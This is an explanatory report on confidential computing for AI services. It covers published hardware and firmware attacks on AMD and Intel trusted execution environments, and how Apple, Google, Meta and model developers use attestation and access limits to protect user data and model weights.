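The Mior team read and changed the memory of a confidential virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless image's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, and the security processor signed a report describing the harmless image. In the hospital example, the developer's key service would receive the expected measurement and could release the weights to software that copied every note. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the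 hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory.

Mior requires more than ordinary administrator rights on the host. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, as well as a device such as a graphics card. In the tests, the researchers altered the firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked. They argue that this falls within AMD's threat model because "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI", the standard type of boot firmware.

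### What AMD has patched

By December 2026, AMD had issued at least a partial fix for each attack in the table.

| Attack | Access needed | AMD chips | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Microcode available since July 2025, platform firmware since June to December 2025, depending on the chip |
| Fabricked | Privileged host software and control of routing at boot | Some Zen 5 products | Firmware fix available |
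| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Microcode dated 12 August 2026, platform firmware due in November |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and an attached device | Confirmed on Zen 5, possible on Zen 3 and Zen 4 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026, platform firmware due in December |

The Mior team tested only one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because it couldn't change the boot firmware on the older generations. For StackWarp, CISPA lists all chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD marks its first two EPYC series as unaffected, probably because those chips don't support SEV-SNP and so have no SEV-SNP guests to attack.

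AMD (2026) released another set of fixes in May for flaws in SEV-SNP and the security processor. One was a missing lock that could let a host administrator gain wide access to the chip's internal management network.

The dates in the table are when AMD supplied its fixes or planned to, not when cloud providers installed them. Server makers first have to include the platform firmware in their own updates, and providers then decide when to install those updates. Customers therefore depend on the same administrators whose access they want to limit. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54510* (2026) links to a Google Cloud security bulletin on Fabricked, so at least one large provider addressed that flaw publicly.

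Attestation gives customers some influence over this process. For most server chips affected by StackWarp, AMD lists the minimum microcode version that a verifier should require. If the developer adds that version to its policy, an unpatched server can't get the model's key. The same approach should work against Mior. That attack forged the measurement, but the chip still signs with a key tied to its real firmware version. However, if the developer raises the minimum before the provider has updated its servers, the service will stop.

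Intel's customers also have patches to install. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November. These covered over 200 flaws, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and some of the fixes announced that day were still pending or unavailable. Most of the named software attacks of 2026 target AMD, but this may partly reflect where researchers have looked, since ETH Zurich teams with shared members produced most of the attacks on AMD's startup process.

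### Circuit boards on the memory connection

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the rest of the server. It lets the attacker observe or interfere with the encrypted data that passes between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Systems attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Forged attestation reports |
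| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing SGX memory, false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Stolen encryption and attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Full control of a protected TDX machine, false attestation |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The cost figures for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two earlier attacks on Intel chips worked only on third-generation Xeon processors, while the TEE.fail attack also worked on the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6.

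WireTap and TEE.fail read encrypted memory traffic without changing it. They work because the memory encryption is deterministic. If a piece of data has only a few possible values, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value. With enough matches at the right moments, the attacker can work out a secret key the software is using.

TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls it a three-minute attack. That makes it conceivable during routine maintenance, though the three minutes don't include the time needed to prepare the equipment or learn to use it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted keys even from AMD machines with ciphertext hiding turned on. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it can't hide electrical signals from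 a board attached to the memory.

Battering RAM and DDRop change what the processor reads. They exploit the lack of a freshness guarantee, which would ensure that memory returns the latest data and not an older encrypted version. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location, so the attacker can move or replay encrypted data. This method doesn't work on DDR5.

DDRop instead blocks selected memory writes, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, but the old value is still in memory and still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to interfere with the tables that separate one virtual machine's memory from another's. They read a victim machine's memory, switched its debug mode on and off, and restored the original settings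 so that it showed no sign of tampering. They also replaced a virtual machine's launch measurement, which could let an altered machine pass as an approved one.

The researchers demonstrated the memory reading and the debug switch only in TDX's default integrity mode. Even so, DDRop was the first attack of this type to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The team is releasing its board designs and attack code, which can help other laboratories check the result but can also help attackers.

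### Why one stolen key affects machines nobody has touched

A key copied from one machine can weaken confidence in all machines of the same type. A verifier usually accepts a report if any genuine chip has signed it. If C is the set of all chips with valid certificates from the maker, the signature check is

Valid(report) ⇔ there is a chip c in C whose key signed the report

The check confirms that some chip in C produced the signature, but not that the chip is in the hospital's chosen data centre. An attacker who extracts the key from their own server can copy it to an ordinary computer and sign reports there. To carry out a diversion attack, they then need only control of the network.

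After such a theft, the provider's own servers still work properly and produce true reports, but the hospital can't distinguish them from forged ones, so a valid signature is no longer good evidence by itself.

The risk grows with the number of accepted chips. If an attacker extracts the key of any given chip with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n keys has leaked is

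1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each accepted chip had a one-in-a-million chance of a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among a million chips would be about 63%. If the verifier accepted only 1,000 chips known to belong to the provider, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. A short list therefore helps against an outsider who attacks their own server, but much less against the provider, whose technicians can reach every chip on the list.

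The chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't help, because the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted. Mior and Fabricked could also let an attacker produce false reports on a server they own, but those attacks need unpatched chips, and a verifier can reject the old firmware.

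### How a forged CPU report compromises the GPU

The GPU's own report doesn't show that the software controlling the GPU is running inside a TEE, because that evidence comes from the CPU.

TEE.fail lets an attacker forge the CPU's report, and according to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys can be used to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. The attacker does not have to break into the GPU chip. In the hospital example, they could run the driver and inference software on an unprotected machine and use the forged report to make both appear to be in a TEE. That machine would receive the hospital's notes and the key to the weights, and the attacker could read both from its memory.

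A genuine GPU report would not reveal the deception. The software on the unprotected machine helps set up the encrypted session with the GPU, so it holds the session keys. If the developer checks only the CPU's report and relies on the virtual machine to check the GPU, the attacker could even leave out the GPU's protections and forge evidence of the check.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Chip makers place physical attacks outside the threat models of these products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans to mitigate TEE.fail for this reason. It gives the same reply in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about attacks that, like Battering RAM, make two addresses refer to the same memory.

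This position has a technical basis. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the Battering RAM researchers as saying that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. A firmware update can't provide that for servers already in use. Locked buildings, cameras and escorted visits are cheaper than a redesign, and they stop most people who might want to attach a circuit board.

But the provider controls the building. A hospital can reasonably rely on the provider's guards to stop a burglar or one dishonest technician, but not to protect it from the provider itself. Yet vendors often describe confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. The makers' threat model is clear in the technical documents, but a customer who reads only that the provider "cannot access" the data would think AMD promises more than it does.

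AMD sometimes defends against physical attacks. In December 2025, it released fixes for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as "defense-in-depth" and still classifies the attack as out of scope. The threat model covers the attacks AMD promises to stop, but AMD may address others when a firmware update is enough.

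Hostile boot firmware causes less disagreement. AMD treats Mior and Fabricked as vulnerabilities and supplies patches, even though both require privileges that few people at a cloud provider have. Cloud companies also help find such flaws. Google, which rents out confidential virtual machines, contributed researchers to Skyfall and DDRop.

### Effort compared with an unprotected server

On an ordinary server, a hypervisor administrator can copy a virtual machine's memory with standard tools. The administrator doesn't need special hardware or a processor flaw, and the latest patches don't prevent the copying. The Mior researchers point out that their attack gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, which already trust the host.

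Another customer can sometimes get this access. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in the host's virtualisation software to read 127 gigabytes of memory on a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean from inside a guest virtual machine. The private memory of a confidential virtual machine should stay unreadable even during such an attack.

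To attack a confidential virtual machine, the attacker needs either physical access or a suitable processor flaw that the provider has not yet patched. The published software attacks can be very reliable once they work, but adapting one to a provider's servers takes expertise. Changing the boot firmware may also require a restart and leave records in the provider's systems. If the software is fully patched, an attacker with physical access also needs an interposer, control of the host's software and enough knowledge to combine them.

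These obstacles stop some people much more effectively than others. An engineer who is curious about a patient's note would have to mount a serious attack instead of running one command. A thief using stolen credentials from another country can't attach a circuit board, and an administrator is very unlikely to carry out any of these attacks by mistake. But a provider that attacks its own customer, by choice or under government orders, already controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the building. It could easily afford the few hundred dollars of equipment, though it would still need specialists.

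ANSSI reached a similar judgement in October 2025, before Fabricked, Mior and DDRop became public. It concluded that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks, but it still recommends the technology as an additional layer of defence. The later attacks support that conclusion and do not undermine the recommendation. Confidential computing protects a customer that already has good reasons to trust its provider against careless staff, tenants who escape their isolation and many intruders. An attestation report is not a good enough reason to trust a provider that the customer would consider too dangerous without a TEE.

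## How deployed AI services and model developers apply these controls

Apple, Google and Meta each run an AI service designed to keep their own staff from reading users' requests. These services combine isolation and attestation with routing that hides who sent a request, and they let outsiders check the software to varying degrees. Much of the public work on protecting model weights consists of requirements and designs, and outsiders can check much less of it.

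### A request's path through Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks an iPhone to summarise a long email about a patient, and the phone needs PCC to do it.

The phone first asks Apple's load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes, and gets a short list of nodes that are probably free. Each node has a certificate, which Apple issues after checking the hardware, and an attestation of its software. The phone applies this rule to each node:

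Use the node ⇔ (its certificate is valid) ∧ (its measurement ∈ L)

L is the set of software releases in a public append-only log. In the earlier example, the developer's administrator could approve image B by quietly editing a list of reference values. To make phones accept altered software, an Apple administrator would have to add its measurement to the log, where anyone could see it.

The phone then encrypts the request so that only the selected nodes can decrypt it. Apple's load balancers and gateways do not have the keys. If a load balancer logged every request during a fault, the log would contain ciphertext and some routing information, but not the doctor's email.

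The routing information leaves out the doctor's identity, but Apple still has to check that the request comes from a legitimate user. The phone proves this with a single-use credential based on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple

m′ = m · r<sup>e</sup> mod N

N and e make up Apple's public key, and "mod N" means taking the remainder after division by N. Apple confirms that the phone may use the service and signs m′ with its private number d:

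s′ = (m′)<sup>d</sup> mod N = m<sup>d</sup> · r mod N

The phone divides out r, which leaves m<sup>d</sup>, a valid signature on m. When the phone later presents this signature, Apple can tell that it signed the token but not which phone the signature was for, because Apple saw only m′, which any token could have produced with a suitable r.

The phone's IP address could still identify it, so a relay run by another company forwards the request and hides the address from Apple. An attacker would have to control both the relay and Apple's load balancer to use the address to steer one doctor's requests to a compromised node.

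Encrypting for only a few nodes also limits what a compromised node can reveal. If the service has n nodes, the phone picks k of them at random, and an attacker controls c, the chance that the attacker can read a given request is at most

c · k / n

With 10,000 nodes, 50 chosen per request and one compromised node (all invented figures), a random choice would include the compromised node 0.5% of the time. The load balancer favours free nodes instead of choosing randomly, but Apple designed the selection so that auditors could detect a bias statistically. Trail of Bits argues in *PCC*, a commentary on Apple's 2024 announcement, that an attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer could fake those statistics unless the auditors took their measurements from the network. Trail of Bits also points out that hiding the sender does not remove names from the request itself. The doctor's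 email, for example, probably contains the patient's name.

The node decrypts the email to process it. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and its design prevents anyone from adding code while it is running. Apple left out remote logins, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so engineers cannot open a break-glass session during an outage. The only log entries and metrics that can leave the node are predefined ones. Trail of Bits suggested that this restriction might make the service less reliable and might keep Apple's engineers from noticing when users' requests no longer resemble the model's training data.

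After returning the summary, the node deletes the email. It also periodically recycles the memory areas that handle users' data, in case something was left behind. The node's data disk gets a new random encryption key at each restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

Some newer features need to keep data longer than one reply. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the table of contents of Apple's PCC security guide in July 2026. It lists an agent that conducts conversations over a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state", meaning it keeps a limited amount of information from one request to the next.

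### What outsiders can check about Apple's service

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. The measurement is public from the start, but researchers may wait almost three months for the software it identifies. During that time, Apple could run a harmful release and replace it, although it could not remove the log entry undetected.

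Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the node software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can use it to check the transparency log's consistency, download releases, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple has also published the source code for some important components, including those that check attestations and filter the node's logs. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run their own code with any privileges, and up to $250,000 for one that obtains request data outside the protected area.

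In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the security company Sentry (2026) reports that its researcher received $150,000 for using these tools to find a flaw that undermined PCC's privacy and security guarantees. Attestation could not have exposed the flaw, because it was in the software that Apple had approved and published.

Outsiders have fewer ways to check the hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple's staff check it again in the presence of an observer from outside the company. According to the accounting firm EY's audit, *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), these controls require several parties, and a node must pass five checks before it receives a certificate. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

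Apple says these quarterly audit reports cover how it sets up, verifies and protects the nodes, and give no assurance about its AI services. EY did not examine physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the nodes. Members of the public must agree not to rely on the report before reading it. The audit is good evidence that Apple follows its own procedures for installing servers, but the hospital could not hold EY responsible if the report turned out to be wrong.

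Trail of Bits' more basic reservation was that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also designs the chip, writes the software and decides which releases enter the log. One Apple engineer acting alone would find it very hard to read the doctor's email. But if Apple chose to certify a malicious node, or a government forced it to, the main obstacles would be the auditors, the outside observer and the risk that an employee would reveal it.

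### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company had used technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its new models, and needed NVIDIA GPUs for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools. The original PCC nodes, which use Apple's own chips, remain in service.

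On Google's servers, Intel TDX isolates the virtual machine, NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the GPU, and Google's Titan chip checks the boot process. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google (*Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, 2026) add that the two companies developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders could inspect it.

Confidential computing normally treats the hypervisor as untrusted and does not verify which one is running. Apple requires attestation of the host as well as the guest, because it does not rely on TDX alone to stop attacks from a privileged position, including side-channel attacks. Attacks like Skyfall need a hostile hypervisor, so they would be much harder to launch on a server that had to attest that it was running the published hypervisor. This protection depends on the host's attestation being sound.

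Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A root of trust is the chip or key on which the rest of a chain of checks depends. In simplified form, the rule is

Accept ⇔ (vendor 1's evidence is valid) ∧ (vendor 2's evidence is valid)

If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of forging each vendor's evidence, and the two attempts were independent, the chance of forging both would be 1 in 10,000. The attempts may not be fully independent, because a technician with physical access to a server can attack both chips.

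InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that an attacker who compromises only Intel, NVIDIA or Google cannot break the verification chain. That seems right about forged evidence. But a flaw in Intel's isolation could expose a server's memory even if all the server's evidence were genuine, and a second root of trust would not prevent that.

The third addition is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC. Like the short list of accepted chips described earlier, it helps against an attacker with a key from their own server, but much less against Google's technicians.

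Inside the virtual machine, a separate process also does the first read of each request, when malformed data is most likely to cause trouble, and the inference software restarts often. The attested keys are in another confidential virtual machine, which receives no outside input. A bug in the inference software is therefore less likely to expose the private key that an attacker needs for a relay attack.

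### How much was in place by December 2026

Apple called the summer of 2026 a preview period, during which PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections". The announcement does not distinguish the protections already working from those still to come. Apple does not appear to have since announced that the full set is in place.

NVIDIA said in June that PCC was already using its GPUs for confidential inference. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in early July that some iOS 26 apps were using Google's servers, after asking users for permission in a pop-up. Apple was therefore handling real requests on Google's servers during the preview period, before the date by which it expected to finish the protections.

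Apple also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, and update its security guide later in 2026. The guide's July table of contents, as recorded by ConductAtlas, has no chapter on Google Cloud. Until Apple publishes the details, a hospital can be reasonably confident about the design but not about how much of it protects a request sent today.

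Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes a four-level scale on which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI services at a conference in June. Services at level 0 rely mainly on policies. Level 1 adds a measured boot and tamper-resistant logs, level 2 adds public verification and protection against singling out users, and level 3 adds defenses against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple places Private Cloud Compute (PCC) at level 3. The scale is useful for comparing services, but Apple wrote it around the features of its own product.

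Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that it could not demand of Apple. Google could not hand over an email it was unable to read. Nor could it substitute its own software, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. A government might instead order Google to tamper with the servers. The second root of trust and the host's attestation are meant to expose some forms of tampering, but Google still controls the buildings that house the servers.

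### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its own users in November 2025. Its first uses included suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of audio recordings, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the parts of the service running on ordinary processors use AMD's confidential virtual machines. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in a hardened system that Google describes as comparable to a typical TEE. Administrators cannot open a command line on the TPU servers, and Google says that nobody can reach users' data even in a break-glass emergency. Relays run by other companies hide users' internet addresses, and anonymous tokens replace their identities. By default, no data may leave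 the system through logs, monitoring tools or crash dumps. Google's analysts see only anonymous statistics.

Google removes much the same powers from its administrators as Apple does, but outsiders can inspect less. A user's device checks only the first server it contacts. That server checks the next one, and so on to the TPUs, so the user depends on Google's software to make the later checks correctly. Google compares the servers' attestations with internal reference values and keeps the resulting keys in an internal system.

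Google publishes only a cryptographic hash of each application program before the program handles any requests, whereas Apple publishes the programs themselves. At launch, Google said it would use later versions to let experts inspect the attestation evidence, open more of the code to inspection, and add the service to its bug bounty programme.

NCC Group, which also reviewed Nitro, audited Private AI Compute before launch. Google says the auditor validated the system's design and made recommendations, and that auditors can examine its programs and source code. A hospital has to rely on the auditor's judgement of Private AI Compute, whereas it could hire its own expert to study Apple's published software.

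### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, so an ordinary cloud AI service would have given Meta's administrators access they did not have before. Private Processing handles the messages in confidential virtual machines instead.

Trail of Bits reviewed the system in August 2025 and did not find the relay attack described earlier. The attack still works against Meta's updated specification if the attacker can also extract the server's private key, which would be difficult for an administrator who can only log in to the host.

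| Service | What administrators lose | What outsiders can check | What users still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Remote logins, general logs, the ability to single out a user | Public log, published software, some source code, research tools | Apple's certificates, chips and approval of software |
| PCC on Google Cloud | The same, when complete | The same, plus the host software, when complete | Apple's approval of software, three other companies' hardware, Google's buildings |
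| Private AI Compute | Command lines, break-glass access, users' identities | Published digests and an outside audit | Google's chips, reference values and internal checks |
| Private Processing | Access to messages from the host | The protocol, which outside researchers have analysed, and an outside audit | AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware, Meta's software, the secrecy of the server's private key |

These services are built for consumers, and a business that wants a particular leading model may not get comparable protection. InfoQ reports that customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock must accept 30 days of data retention, and that Bedrock previously retained nothing. InfoQ also quotes a practitioner who distinguishes zero data retention from "zero operator access", under which a company's staff cannot see the data.

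### What RAND asks of systems that hold dangerous models

A developer keeps copies of its model's weights for training, testing and backup, and its engineers normally need to work with them. Protecting the weights therefore means restricting people who have good reasons to access them.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sets out a scale of protection that runs from level 1 to level 5. Levels 4 and 5 are for models with dangerous capabilities and are meant to protect against attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups and other leading hacking organisations to the most capable nation-states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's requirements for confidential computing at these two levels. The last column compares each requirement with the current state of the technology.

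| Requirement | Level | Whom it is meant to stop | Present difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The TEE resists physical attacks | 4 and 5 | A technician or spy with access to the server | AMD and Intel exclude such attacks from their server products' threat models |
| The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and stays there | 4 and 5 | An administrator who edits a key policy | The key must survive restarts without leaving protected memory |
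| The developer specifies, audits and signs the code in advance | 4 and 5 | An insider who adds code that copies the weights | Someone competent has to review every release |
| Experts search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights | 5 | An attacker with an unpublished flaw | Few people have the skills, and the components come from many companies |

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels "when available", which allows for the limits of current hardware. Read strictly, though, the first requirement rules out an ordinary confidential virtual machine from AMD or Intel. Guards, sealed servers and hardware ledgers partly compensate for this weakness, but they do not make the processor itself resistant to physical attack.

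### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

In June 2025 the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic published a design for confidential inference. The design divides the work into building the program that will run in the TEE, encrypting the model, and running the service.

The program in the TEE loads a model and answers requests. It should contain no secrets, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract them. It communicates with the outside only through a narrow channel to an ordinary program on the host, which fetches the encrypted weights and relays messages. The program in the TEE decrypts the weights only after a key service has accepted its attestation.

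The design uses two layers of keys. One key, K<sub>1</sub>, encrypts the weights W, and a second, K<sub>2</sub>, encrypts the first:

Stored on disk: E<sub>K₁</sub>(W) and E<sub>K₂</sub>(K<sub>1</sub>)

The key service keeps K<sub>2</sub>. The TEE sends it the encrypted K<sub>1</sub>, and the service returns K<sub>1</sub> encrypted so that only that TEE can decrypt it. The provider can store both items on disk because neither is useful without K<sub>2</sub>.

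Whoever can edit the key service's policy can still get the weights, as in the earlier example of image B. At levels 4 and 5, RAND's requirement effectively puts the key service inside the TEE, which removes the separate policy that an administrator could edit. However, some current TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the key service might have to run continuously and keep its keys in memory. If every copy of the service stopped at once, the developer would lose the key to its encrypted weights unless it had a backup, which would also need protection.

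Old software is another risk. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 1 of its program and moves to version 2, but forgets to remove version 1 from the list of accepted measurements. An attacker can launch version 1 in a genuine TEE, pass attestation, receive the key and then use the known flaw to steal the weights. The developer must remove old versions promptly, which requires an administrator with the right to edit the list.

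The computers that build the program need protection too, since an intruder there could insert code that would pass as genuine in every later check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to include as little outside software as possible. They also warn that an attacker who steals encrypted weights can keep them until the key is stolen or someone finds a way to break the encryption.

### Keeping weights from the developer's own staff

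Encrypting a finished model does not protect it from the people who trained it, because they may already have an unencrypted copy. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the model owner's staff never have direct access to them.

A developer could train the model on ordinary servers with strong protections, encrypt it, and immediately destroy the unencrypted copies. This is easier with existing systems, but administrators of the training servers could copy the weights before the developer destroyed them, and a single forgotten backup would leave the weights exposed. The developer could instead do all the training inside TEEs and encrypt the finished model there. That would keep administrators from accessing the unencrypted weights, but confidential mode slows training, and large training runs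 need many servers.

Researchers would also have to work differently. An engineer investigating a model's strange answer may need to examine its internal numbers, and someone preparing a new version may need to change them. If nobody can open the weights directly, each of these tasks needs an approved program that runs inside the TEE and releases only permitted results. The program would have to be strict enough to prevent someone from extracting the weights a little at a time, without obstructing research, including research into the model's safety.

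The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents design principles, and it is not evidence that Anthropic runs its models this way. It describes confidential training only briefly, as a topic outside its scope.

### Two-person access and limits on outbound data

Anthropic reported using some simpler controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said that it required two people to approve access to model weights and had begun to limit how quickly data could leave the systems holding the weights.

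The limit on outbound data works because weights are very large and a model's replies are small. If the weights take up S bytes and at most B bytes can leave each second, copying them takes at least

T = S / B

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the service produces a million tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes each, it needs to send out only 4 megabytes per second. With outbound traffic capped at that rate, the copy would take nearly six days, even if the thief used all of the capacity and customers received no replies. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid attention would need more than a year and a half. These figures are illustrative, and compressing the weights would shorten the times.

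Such a limit is valuable because it also slows a thief who has valid credentials, which gives the developer time to notice the theft as long as somebody is watching the traffic. It doesn't stop a person who carries a disk out, and it works only if it covers every route out of the system.

Both controls are policy-enforced unless the developer builds them into hardware or measured software, so their administrators may be able to weaken them. Outsiders have nothing like Apple's public log to check whether a developer's limits on access to its weights are switched on.
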